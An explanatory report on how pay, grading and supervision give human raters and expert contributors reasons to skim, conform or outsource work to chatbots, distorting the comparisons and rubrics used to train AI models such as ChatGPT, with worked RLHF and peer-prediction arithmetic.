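# How the incentives of human experts and raters distort AI training data, and how to collect honest judgments

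## Who supplies human data for AI, and what they stand to gain

Companies that build AI models such as ChatGPT first train them on huge amounts of existing text. They then use a much smaller amount of material that people make for the purpose, both to turn the model into a useful assistant and to test how good it is. Lawyers write ideal answers to legal questions, doctors mark medical advice against a checklist, and less specialised workers choose between pairs of replies. In this report, contributors are the people who supply this material, and the collector is the laboratory, company or research team that commissions it.

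Contributors may want to earn more per hour, pass an assessment, win a prize, impress colleagues or push the model in a direction they favour. When such an aim affects what they write, the model learns from something other than their honest opinion, and whoever collects the data often cannot detect this by examining it.

### The kinds of human data

A demonstration is a task that a contributor, called a demonstrator, performs for a model to imitate, such as writing the ideal reply to a customer. A comparison is a rater's report of which of two model outputs is better. Raters also give grades, either as a single score or as a set of ticks against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for testing AI models, uses rubrics, and physicians decide whether an answer meets a given criterion. Experts also write questions with answers, which collectors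 use to train a model and to find out what it cannot yet do.

A program can check whether code runs, so a model can learn coding by trial and error, but no such check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. The journalist Josh Dzieza, in a feature for The Verge that also ran in Chinese on 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), reports that AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write rubrics, which list what counts as good work. On one project he describes, several hundred people spent hours on each task, making up a user question, writing an ideal answer and listing in detail what made it ideal.

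Many jobs mix these kinds. For example, Cox found in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026) that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and rate and criticise several replies.

### From a rater's screen to the trained model

Suppose a collector asks a doctor to compare two answers to a question from a 78-year-old woman. She takes the blood thinner warfarin, has hit her head, has a headache and wants to know whether ibuprofen is safe. Answer A is three sentences long and tells her to go to an emergency department now, because she may be bleeding inside the skull. Answer B is a page of friendly, well-organised advice that rightly tells her to avoid ibuprofen and suggests paracetamol, but never mentions the hospital. The doctor reads both and chooses A.

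When a rater clicks on answer A, the choice means only that A is better than the alternative on the screen. Both answers could be poor, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some interfaces also ask raters how much better the preferred answer is, on a five- or eight-point scale, but collectors often reduce the rating to A or B before training.

The classic way of using such clicks is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI's researchers described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They first trained an existing model, GPT-3, to imitate demonstrations. Contributors then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs to train a reward model. This second model takes a prompt and an answer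 and produces a single score, which is higher for answers a rater would probably prefer. Finally, the researchers trained the first model to produce answers that get high scores.

The Bradley–Terry formula links the clicks to the numbers. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

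The probability that a rater picks A over B depends only on the gap between their scores. If r_A is 1.2 and r_B is 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the probability is 0.69. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' clicks as probable as possible. As Lambert sets out, it does this by minimising −ln P(chosen over rejected), averaged over all the comparisons. For the doctor's click on A, this loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. Had she clicked B, the loss would have been −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and training would have pushed the gap a little over twice as strongly, in the opposite direction. An unexpected click therefore changes the reward model more than an expected one, whether it comes from insight or a slip of the finger.

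The last step doesn't involve the doctors, and the roughly 31,000 prompts the InstructGPT researchers used for it had no human labels. The model answered each prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that had imitated the demonstrations. The trained model will therefore write more of whatever answers the doctors' clicks trained the reward model to score highly, whether those are answers that send injured patients to hospital or long, friendly ones.

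Laboratories have added much to this recipe. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change from a single pipeline in 2022 to reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks and, by 2026, to recipes built around many specialist models. Human comparisons still matter for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

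### The workforce

No public count exists of who does this work for the leading laboratories. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released all its human preference data and explained how it was collected. The most systematic figures come from academic research in natural language processing (NLP). In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from published papers. Crowd workers did 46.7% of the tasks in 2018–21 and 25.0% in 2022–25, while the share done by other named groups, such as students, experts and colleagues, rose from 32.2% to 53.1%. Job advertisements and press reports suggest that commercial collectors have also sought expertise, but these sources don't provide comparable percentages.

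Crowd workers take short tasks from an online platform. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) recruited 400 people through the platform Prolific, nine in ten of them from Africa, and paid them about $15 an hour to compare texts. The study hid items among the 25 pairs each person saw to catch anyone who was not reading. Other platforms pay far less. The survey *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) puts average platform earnings at about $59 a month for some 12 hours a week, or roughly a dollar an hour, and 83% of the workers said their main motive was financial necessity.

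In the United States, contractors employ raters on behalf of large technology companies. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers by the Communications Workers of America union, reports a median wage of $15 an hour. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week waiting at the computer for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. The sample is small and the union has an interest in publicising bad conditions, but unpaid waiting would give anyone a reason to hurry once a task appears.

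Professionals usually find this work through intermediaries such as Mercor, Surge AI and Outlier. Dzieza reports Mercor's claim that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives that figure for civil rights attorneys, and The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026) quotes $250 an hour for a dermatologist. But AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists median advertised rates in law, medicine and finance from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another.

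Workers are assessed before their first task and throughout the work. Applicants for Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, which pays $50 to $60 an hour, must talk to an AI interviewer and complete a paid test. According to the advertisement, projects may end early "depending on needs and performance". Katya, a former content marketer in Dzieza's feature, had to install monitoring software. Her first project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor told everyone that it was over. Dzieza writes, in a passage that Longreads reprinted, that earning decent money takes speed, luck, the right expertise and satisfying each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the people who accept these terms as laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time workers with a second job, and new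 graduates with advanced degrees. Many of them probably care more about the next contract than about any one label.

Employees and researchers supply data too. Authors labelled their own material in 10.5% of the recent tasks that Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined, up from 6.7%. The true share may be higher in papers that evaluate models, where authors often don't report who did the rating. These contributors seldom need the fee. They gain a finished paper or product, and they often know which result would help it.

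Volunteers include visitors to Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and ordinary users who click a thumbs up or down. They are unpaid, and no one assesses their work. People who collect very hard test questions sometimes offer prizes, which attract experts who would not do routine rating.

### What a person judges and what the person reports

Data collectors want a contributor's judgment, meaning what she would conclude about the question after giving it proper attention, but they receive only her report, meaning what she clicks or types.

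Whether a rating is honest depends on what the rater was asked. One of the OpenAI guides that Cox saw calls for replies that are "clear, natural and appropriately warm". A doctor who thinks warmth is irrelevant but applies the guide faithfully is still reporting honestly, because the collector asked her to apply the guide, not to give her own taste. Four things can make her report differ from her judgment or leave her with no judgment to report. A fifth can spoil a dataset even when every report in it is honest.

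Too little effort is the most familiar problem. Reading both answers to the warfarin question closely might take the doctor four minutes. Skimming them might take twenty seconds, but the long answer B looks more thorough when skimmed. If the collector pays per comparison, she earns less per hour by reading carefully. Contributors don't always choose to rush, though. In the Communications Workers of America survey, more than half of the workers who had a target time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately.

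A doctor can also read two answers carefully, conclude that A is better, and click B to please an assessor. Perhaps a reviewer at the intermediary has twice marked her down for preferring short answers, and she needs the contract. In that case the collector's own checking caused the error, and giving her more time would not help because she already knows which answer is better.

Another doctor might click B to influence the model's behavior rather than to please the reviewer. She may believe that emergency departments are overcrowded and that chatbots should encourage people to stay at home. Or she may think A is slightly better but mark it "much better" to give her preference more weight, which works only if the collector uses the strength of a preference in training. In the union survey, 52% of contributors believed they were training AI to replace other workers' jobs, and 36% believed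 they were training it to replace their own. Such beliefs could motivate misreporting, but they are far from evidence that anyone does it. Promising the doctor that no reviewer will see her click would remove her reason to please, while promising that the data will never reach a model would remove her reason to steer it.

Sometimes a doctor has no settled judgment to report. If two answers both send a patient to hospital and differ only in how much they explain, she may have no preference until she is required to choose. Something similar happened in *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), in which three physicians compared simulated patients. One, a gastroenterologist, marked 22 of 41 pairs "comparable", mostly in cases outside the specialty, and the researchers attributed this to limited confidence. On a scale with no middle point, all 22 would have been recorded as preferences.

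Disagreement between doctors is weaker evidence of the same problem, because two doctors can hold firm and opposite views. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians marked AI answers. Their average kappa on whether an answer was correct was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed far less on how hard the questions were. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases, mostly over answers of middling quality. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference to the odds of a split. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled them but explained only about 3% of the variation, so better-written questions probably wouldn't settle most disputes.

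Selection distorts the data even when every report is honest. The doctors who accept $24 an hour are probably not a fair sample of those who would accept $300, and each group may honestly prefer different answers. Collectors also choose which reports and items to keep. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* excluded 158 of its 400 participants, almost 40%, under rules meant to ensure quality. If a collector keeps only the comparisons on which every doctor agrees, the original warfarin pair will probably remain, but the pairs on which careful doctors disagree will be removed.

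It is also unclear what a given filter selects for. The InstructGPT researchers chose their roughly 40 contractors partly with a screening test of sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful outputs. They also told the contractors to skip prompts whose meaning was very unclear. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group from the same suppliers, who had taken no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

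## Pay per item, hidden effort and work handed to chatbots

Suppose a collector pays the doctor in the warfarin example $1 for each pair of answers she compares. If she reads both answers carefully, each pair takes six minutes and she earns $10 an hour. If she skims, each pair takes ninety seconds and she earns $40 an hour. The collector receives only her clicks, and can't tell from them how carefully she read. Economists call this moral hazard, a situation where one side wants effort it can't observe and the other has to give up time to provide it.

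Timing her would catch the worst cases, but it would also catch people who are just quick. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* found that people labelling images performed only slightly worse when they had less time to look at each one. Two pages of medical advice take longer to read than a picture takes to look at, so rushing probably does more harm there. But the collector would still have to know how long a careful doctor needs for each pair before it could call anyone careless.

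### Guessing and other shortcuts

The simplest mathematical description of such a rater supposes that she reads some pairs and guesses on the rest. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, build this from two numbers. The first, p, is the probability that a careful rater would prefer answer A. The second, η (the Greek letter eta), is the probability that this particular rater attends to a pair. When she doesn't attend, she flips a coin. The chance that she reports A is then

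P(report A) = ηp + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

If nine in ten careful doctors would choose A, the answer that sends the patient to hospital, and our doctor attends to 60% of her pairs and guesses on the rest, she reports A with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.74. Inattention moves this probability towards one half but never past it. As long as raters attend to some of their pairs, most of a large enough group will choose A, so the collector can make up for carelessness by hiring more raters.

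That reassurance holds only if careless doctors choose at random, as if flipping a coin. A doctor who skims the warfarin pair leans towards the longer answer, B. Suppose skimming doctors pick A only 20% of the time. The table compares coin-flipping with skimming, assuming each careless judgment takes ninety seconds.

| Pairs read carefully | Hourly earnings | Chance of reporting A if she otherwise flips a coin | Chance of reporting A if she otherwise skims |
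|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 60% | $14.29 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 40% | $18.18 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| 0% | $40.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

If doctors read fewer than about 43% of the pairs, most clicks overall favour the dangerous answer, and hiring more doctors only makes the collector more confident in it. Liu and colleagues' model leaves out such shortcuts. It also assumes that raters are equally likely to read every pair carefully, but a rater paid $1 an item has the most reason to skim the longest answers.

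OpenAI encountered a shortcut of this kind in 2019, in one of the first attempts to train a language model on human comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to pick the best of several short summaries and trained a version of GPT-2, an early ancestor of ChatGPT, on their choices. They wanted a model that summarised, but it learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the article, skipping irrelevant opening lines, and raters scored the results highly. The researchers suspected that raters were relying on simple rules of thumb. A copied sentence is quick to check and unlikely to be false, while checking a summary in fresh words requires careful reading.

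Auditing raters takes a lot of expert work. Liu and colleagues calculated how many of a rater's labels an expert would have to re-examine to tell a careless rater from a careful one, even with the best possible statistical test. On three of four public preference datasets, it took between 100 and 500 labels per rater to bring the errors down to a reasonable level. It takes this many because most pairs in those datasets are close calls, and where careful people split evenly, their honest answers can't be told apart from random ones. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, the expert has to redo a few hundred of them, which saves little over hiring the expert to do the rating.

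Their cheaper alternative is to show a rater some pairs twice and count how often she repeats her answer. A rater who attends to 60% of pairs, always repeats her answer on those and guesses on the rest would agree with herself 80% of the time. This works well for detecting raters who guess, but a rater who always clicks on the longer answer would agree with herself every time and appear fully attentive.

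### What happens when the pay changes

Mason and Watts (2009) ran the first well-known test of whether paying more improves the work. They paid online workers a fixed amount for each task and let them do as many as they liked. Workers who earned more per task completed more tasks but did them no better, as Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) recount in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*. Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, in which better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more and so felt no better paid than the others. Workers did put in more effort when they earned money only after finishing a whole bundle of tasks than when they earned it task by task.

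By contrast, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that paying more improved the work. They hired 1,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for short online tasks, to proofread an article with 20 inserted spelling mistakes. Everyone was offered 50 cents. After accepting, some workers learned that they would get an extra $1 however well they did, and others that they would get it only if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Both groups found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than workers with no bonus. The conditional bonus cost less, with an average total payment of 97 cents per worker instead of $1.50.

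An unconditional dollar made people proofread better, apparently because clients on MTurk can reject work. A worker whose work is rejected earns nothing and her approval rating falls, and many clients won't hire people with low ratings. To test this explanation, Ho and colleagues told half the workers that they would certainly be paid if they found a single mistake, and put one in the first few lines. Workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes when they had this guarantee. Even flat pay on MTurk therefore seems to work partly as pay for performance, because workers fear rejection without knowing what standard they have to meet.

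The researchers turned this into a small model. A worker picks the quality of work that gives her the largest value of

base pay × P(base pay | quality) + bonus × P(bonus | quality) − cost of that quality

where the probabilities are her own guesses. If the collector guarantees the base pay, the first probability is 1 at any quality and gives her no reason to work harder. If the collector raises the base pay without a guarantee, she has more to lose from a rejection and takes more care. This would also reconcile the two experiments. Ho and colleagues suggest that in the earlier studies the tasks were easy, or the instructions had already told workers what was good enough.

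A bonus has to be large enough to notice. In another proofreading experiment, a 5-cent bonus made little if any difference, and workers found about 1.4 more mistakes for each additional dollar. The target for earning the bonus mattered less. Workers did better than the control group whether they had to find 25% or 75% of the mistakes other people had found, but a target of 100% gave no clear benefit, possibly because some workers gave up. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) had found that the size of a bonus alone changed neither effort nor quality, but its smallest bonus was already four times the base pay, and it had no group without a bonus. People in that study did work harder when the bonus rose from one task to the next, and less hard when it fell. A collector that cuts rates in the middle of a project might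 therefore get worse work than one that paid the lower rate from the start.

None of this helps if trying harder doesn't produce better work. In the proofreading task, workers found 0.42 more mistakes for each extra minute they spent, and bonuses improved their results. Workers who spent longer looking for differences between pairs of pictures also did better, and bonuses helped there too. But when Ho and colleagues asked 400 people to transcribe short recordings of heavily accented speech, those who took longer did no better, and bonuses made no difference. The control group got only 75.4% of the words right, which left plenty of room to improve, but the workers probably couldn't make out the rest.

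Extra effort may or may not improve ratings of model answers. It almost certainly helps in the warfarin comparison, because a doctor who reads to the end of answer B will notice that the hospital is missing. A comparison between two good answers in a specialty she doesn't know may be more like the accented recordings. Ho and colleagues recommend a pilot that pays a few workers a flat rate and checks whether those who take longer do better. To run this pilot on comparisons, the collector would first need a way to measure rating quality, which again means checking ratings against known answers or other people's judgments.

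### By the item or by the hour

If skimming pays $40 an hour and reading pays $10, the collector could pay by the hour instead. Mao and colleagues compared paying by the item with paying for time on a task with known answers. They took graphs of stars' brightness from Planet Hunters, whose volunteers look for the small dips that occur when a planet passes in front of its star, and added simulated dips to some of the graphs. They then paid MTurk workers by the graph, by the minute, or for each dip they marked, even if the mark was wrong.

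In a pilot, the researchers set the rates so that everyone would earn $4.80 an hour if they worked like the volunteers. But workers paid per mark averaged almost $11 an hour, and some made over $30. The researchers lowered the piece rates and ran the experiment again with 356 people.

| Pay | Hourly earnings | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Share of marks that were correct | Share of dips found |
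|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per mark | $4.80 | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| Per graph | $5.58 | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| Per minute | $4.80 | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Unpaid volunteers | none | not comparable | 1.25 | 65.6% | 51.8% |

Workers paid per minute spent over 60% longer on each graph than those paid per graph, and they were more accurate. As one would expect, they were also idle more often, for about 15% of the time compared with 10% for workers paid per graph. Workers paid per mark made the most marks and the largest share of wrong ones. Many of them may not have been cheating, since a faint dip is ambiguous and someone paid for each dip they see could honestly come to see more. For the same reason, a collector that paid doctors for each error they found in a model's answer should expect them to report too many.

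Pay per item works better where a bad item is easy to spot. A badly fitted windscreen, for example, leaks, and the customer brings the car back. Mao and colleagues cite Lazear's study of a windscreen company that became 44% more productive after it switched from hourly wages to pay per windscreen, under a policy that discouraged shoddy work.

A larger and more recent experiment also found that hourly pay lowers output. Herbst (2025), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, had 3,030 people on Prolific type out handwritten text for five minutes. A control group earned 3 cents a sentence. Everyone else could choose between that rate and an hourly wage, which Herbst set at random between $1.20 and $21. The random offers let him separate the effect of hourly pay from differences in who chose it. Hourly pay reduced output by 6.4% of the average. That is a small loss if workers took more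 care, but his measure of output counts sentences with mistakes as well as correct ones, so the main result doesn't show whether they did.

The typists' choice of pay scheme may matter more to a collector, because the most productive typists tended to refuse even a generous hourly wage and stay with pay per sentence. A collector that moves from pay per item to pay per hour should therefore expect to lose some of its fastest contributors. That would hurt a typing project, but the fastest raters may well be the people who skim, and a collector of ratings might benefit from losing them.

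Some of the companies that hire experts for AI laboratories have drawn the same conclusion. Mercor's *Incentive Structures*, a guide for its customers, recommends hourly pay, at least at first, and describes it as the model many top laboratories use. According to the guide, pay per task makes people rush and skip hard tasks in favour of short, easy ones. Skipping hard tasks would distort a dataset even if everyone did the easy ones perfectly. Mercor has a financial interest in how contributors are paid, since it takes a percentage of what they earn, but its claim about rushing agrees with the planet experiment.

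An hourly wage can turn back into pay per item without a change to the contract. Mercor suggests that customers who worry about slow work could cap the paid time for each task or add bonuses for volume. If the cap on the warfarin pair is three minutes, a doctor who needs six works the last three unpaid. Many raters in the Communications Workers of America survey found their target times too short. Those targets would have a similar effect if raters who missed them risked not getting the next task.

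### Handing the work to a chatbot

Skimming at least requires the doctor to look at the answers, but today she can paste the task into a chatbot and, if the task requires written text, paste the reply back. This is the strongest shortcut for contributors because it saves the most time and produces work that looks careful.

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) measured chatbot use among crowd workers about six months after ChatGPT appeared. They paid MTurk workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. They estimated that each summary would take four minutes, which works out to $15 an hour. A worker who got the summary from ChatGPT in thirty seconds would make $120 an hour.

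The researchers collected 46 summaries from 44 people. General-purpose AI detectors did badly on such summaries, and one recognised only six of ten that ChatGPT had written. The researchers therefore trained their own detector on human summaries from before ChatGPT and on ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts. It classed 21 of the 46 as machine-written, or 15 with a stricter threshold, which gives the often-quoted range of 33% to 46%. Keystroke records supported the result, as five workers had typed everything themselves and the detector classed all five as human. However, the sample is tiny, and the researchers had picked a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot.

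Later estimates of chatbot use vary too widely for a single rate for "crowd workers" to mean much. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on privacy and drones on two platforms in July and August 2025, recording keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs. They suspected chatbot use in 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. All respondents had approval ratings above 98%, so a high rating did not keep chatbot users out. Other studies they review put the figure at 21% of focus-group participants and 30% of open-ended answers, and 34% of people admitted chatbot use when asked.

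Xu and Malkin could not tell for certain who had used a chatbot, and they counted people who had a chatbot polish their own answer together with people who had it write the whole answer. On Prolific, they found no suspected cases among 50 people they had asked not to use AI, compared with four among 50 people they hadn't asked. That is encouraging, but the difference could be luck. On MTurk, they disabled copying and pasting, and the quality of the answers got worse. Presumably many of the people who would have pasted in a chatbot's answer typed something short instead of thinking about the question.

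Most of these people were answering surveys for a dollar or two. Professionals who train AI models earn far more and sign contracts that forbid chatbots, yet some use them anyway. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed contractors who work on OpenAI's models through other companies. One said that people use AI "all the time" and that it is the surest way to lose the job. Another had been fired for it, in a letter that cited the "authenticity" of the work, and told Cox, "I just needed a little boost". Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors he interviewed, said that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so.

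Cox also obtained instructions for the reviewers who look for AI use. Reviewers may not use detection software, which the instructions call unreliable, or any AI, including Grammarly and machine translation. They look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots, such as too many dashes, and work that arrives very quickly. They should judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. They must not tell contractors why they suspect them, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

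That secrecy makes sense against someone who is cheating, but it leaves an honest contributor with no way to answer the charge, and a quick expert who writes tidy, formal English could easily raise suspicion. The dismissals also don't show how common the practice is, because some of the projects involve more than ten thousand contractors and reviewers catch only those whose text shows signs of it. Contractors who rewrite a chatbot's answer in their own style, or wait ten minutes before submitting it, probably keep their jobs.

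Chatbot use is even harder to detect in comparisons than in written answers, because a click leaves no text to check for signs of machine writing. A doctor can photograph two answers about warfarin with her phone, ask a chatbot which is better and click accordingly, and the collector's keystroke log will show nothing unusual. Neither Veselovsky and colleagues nor Xu and Malkin tried to measure this, since both looked for machine-written text.

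A good chatbot would probably catch the missing hospital, which a skimming doctor might not, so for some tasks the collector may well get more accurate labels if the doctor uses one. But as Veselovsky and colleagues point out, the collector is then paying a doctor's fee for something it could have had for a few cents. It also loses the human check on the model that it was paying for. Contributors who ask the same chatbot will share its mistakes, too. In the table above, the skimming doctors all leaned towards the longer answer but still differed among themselves. If a third of the doctors consult one chatbot and it picks B, nearly all of that third will report B, and their agreement will look like expert consensus.

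Hourly pay takes away the reward for finishing forty items instead of ten, but it doesn't remove the temptation to use a chatbot. The chatbot still spares the contributor tedious work, and she can be paid while it does the reading. The dismissed contractor complained more about boredom than money, saying there was "no joy in the work".

### Whether pay drives out interest

Some researchers think this boredom is the real problem and that pay makes it worse. In *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue that people who contribute because they find something interesting or worthwhile produce better data than people who do it for money, and that money gradually destroys the interest. Their main psychological evidence is a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing. Some were promised a reward for drawing, some got one as a surprise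 and some got nothing. Later, when there were no more rewards, the children who had been promised one spent much less of their free time drawing than the others. Judges also rated the drawings these children had made for the reward as slightly worse.

Psychologists explain this in two ways. One is that people work out why they do things partly by watching themselves, so a child who has drawn for a prize concludes that she draws for prizes. The other is that a reward feels like control, and people enjoy an activity less when someone else controls it. Santy and colleagues apply both explanations to data work. As contributors lose interest, platforms raise the rewards and tighten supervision. Contributors then do whatever is quickest, and the platforms tighten supervision again. On this account, people who have stopped caring about a task can be expected to hand it to a chatbot. Santy and colleagues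 recommend using pay sparingly and learning from places where people contribute freely, such as Wikipedia, or from games that produce useful data as people play.

The pay experiments give only limited support to the argument that money drives out care. Ho and colleagues found that an extra dollar improved proofreading, with or without conditions, which is evidence against such an effect in the short run. A study by Gneezy and Rustichini, which Ho and colleagues describe, gives the argument some support. Students answering questions from an intelligence test scored higher with a decent bonus for correct answers than with no bonus, but lower with a very small one. A token payment may therefore be the worst choice, which conflicts with the advice to use pay sparingly.

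The evidence on whether volunteers do better than paid workers is mixed. In the planet experiment, volunteers found slightly more of the dips than any paid group and held up better on the hardest graphs, but workers paid by the minute made fewer false marks. In *Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions* (2025), Wallace, Massachi and colleagues studied a public table of computer science professors that anyone can edit. Unpaid visitors' edits were 1.9 times as accurate as those of paid crowd workers for hard-to-find facts, and 1.5 times as accurate for edits that required knowledge of the field. But the visitors came to the site on their own, many presumably because they work or study in computer science, while the paid workers came for the fee. That difference could explain the whole gap, even if pay harmed no one's motivation.

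The experiments can't rule out that pay erodes interest slowly. Ho and colleagues' picture task took under nine minutes on average, and Herbst's typing task took five. None of the experiments followed people who rated chatbot answers for a year. The children in the drawing experiment also differ from most raters because they liked drawing before anyone offered them a reward. Few people compare chatbot answers as a hobby, so there may be little interest for pay to destroy. The argument looks strongest for contributors who start with an interest, such as Arena's visitors, who vote without pay, or a doctor who agrees to rate medical answers because she is worried about what patients are reading. If a collector began paying Arena's visitors a few cents a vote, it might get more votes from people who care less.

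A surprising result from the proofreading study also counts against the advice to loosen control. When Ho and colleagues promised workers payment for almost any effort, the workers found 1.5 fewer mistakes. The promise removed the threat of rejection and, with it, much of the supervision that Santy and colleagues blame for driving out interest. At least in a short task for a stranger, people seem to have read more carefully because they thought someone might be checking.

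## Raters who are graded on agreement with others

Checking makes people work harder, but at whatever the checker counts as good work. Most comparisons between chatbot answers have no answer key, so data collectors often compare a rater's choice with a colleague's or a reviewer's and keep the raters who match. A doctor who wants to stay on such a project has to consider which answer the others will pick as well as which is better, but only matching the others affects her income.

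### Entry tests, reviewers and removal

Applicants are graded before their first paid task. Mercor's AI interview lasts 20 minutes and can be retaken up to three times, according to Contrary Research, which analyses companies for an investment firm. For some roles, applicants also assess chatbot answers against a rubric. A pass carries over to similar roles, so one test can decide whether a physician gets work on several projects. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 53% of workers said they were not paid for time spent on qualifying tests.

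OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers used agreement to screen raters, but Anthropic's researchers did not. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that in 2022 Anthropic's researchers banned a few people for very poor work and otherwise chose contributors for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. They hoped a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more closely checked one. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts agreement in Anthropic's data at 63%, compared with about 73% among OpenAI's screened contractors. The higher agreement doesn't mean OpenAI's labels are better, because the two groups compared different answers and honest differences of opinion lower agreement just as carelessness does.

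Once raters are working, reviewers check what they submit. Cox found that the reviewers on OpenAI's projects are often contractors too. Some suppliers also use test tasks, including gold questions, which have a known answer. A rater at Telus, which supplies raters to Google, told the union that the company grades people on quality-control tasks every week. A worker at another supplier, GlobalLogic, said that raters had to reach 97% accuracy even though the guidelines didn't cover many of the answers they saw. On comparisons like OpenAI's, almost no one who gave honest opinions could match a colleague 97% of the time.

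Workers who fall short can lose income. In the same survey, 31% of workers said that a company had suspended them, and 88% of those went unpaid during the suspension. Only 14% found it completely clear what they had to do to stay in good standing, while 50% found the metrics somewhat unclear and 36% found them very unclear.

The screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes a similar experience in a Wired article excerpted by Longreads (2026). She queued on a 24-hour video call to discuss a task with a reviewer, and between February and April 2026 four platforms hired and dismissed her on seven projects. Mercor told her that it tries to give notice when projects change, so some of these jobs probably ended for reasons unrelated to her work. Still, raters who can't tell why their last job ended have good reason to avoid standing out in the next one.

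### Why guessing the common answer pays

The simplest way to grade raters without an answer key is output agreement, which pays a rater when her answer matches someone else's. *Peer Neighborhood Mechanisms* (2023) traces the method to a 2004 paper by Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish, who built a game in which two strangers labelled the same picture and scored when their words matched. The method remains popular because it is simple, according to *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025).

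Suppose a collector pays the doctor in the warfarin example a $1 bonus whenever her choice matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. She knows from earlier pairs that her colleagues pick the shorter answer only 30% of the time. In this pair, she thinks the shorter answer, A, is better because it sends the patient to hospital. Her own judgment is some evidence of what other doctors will notice, so she raises her estimate that the colleague will choose A from 30% to 40%. Her expected bonus is therefore 40 cents if she reports A and 60 cents if she reports B, the answer she thinks is worse.

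In general, her expected bonus is

$1 × P(colleague reports the same answer | her own judgment)

as *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) shows in its analysis of output agreement. Her opinion affects her pay only through what it tells her about the colleague.

As Zhang, Pennock and colleagues point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), output agreement therefore encourages people to over-report the majority answer. It rewards honesty if raters' judgments are "self-dominating", which means that each rater, whatever she concludes, thinks her colleague is more likely to have reached the same conclusion than any other. The doctor's 40% estimate fails this test. Her beliefs meet a weaker condition, because she thinks the colleague is more likely to choose A when she prefers A herself than when she prefers B. Some payment rules need only this, because they pay more for a match on an uncommon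 answer.

If, as above, 30% of honest judgments favour the shorter answer and a colleague shares such a judgment 40% of the time, two honest raters will both choose the shorter answer on 12% of pairs (0.3 × 0.4). They will disagree on 36% and both choose the longer answer on the other 52%, so they match on 64% of pairs. A rater who always clicks on the longer answer, without reading anything, matches an honest colleague on 70%.

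Suppose the collector keeps only raters who match on at least 67 of 100 pairs. The honest rater then has roughly a 30% chance of keeping her job, and the rater who never reads has a 78% chance.

Conforming also pays better as more people do it. If half of the doctors who prefer the shorter answer start reporting the longer one, our doctor's chance of a match when she reports the shorter one falls from 40% to 20%. If everyone always picks the longer answer, they all match every time and earn the maximum. The collector would see agreement rise from 64% to 100% and might well mistake this for better work, even though the data had lost three in ten honest judgments. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* describes this kind of coordination as a general weakness of output agreement.

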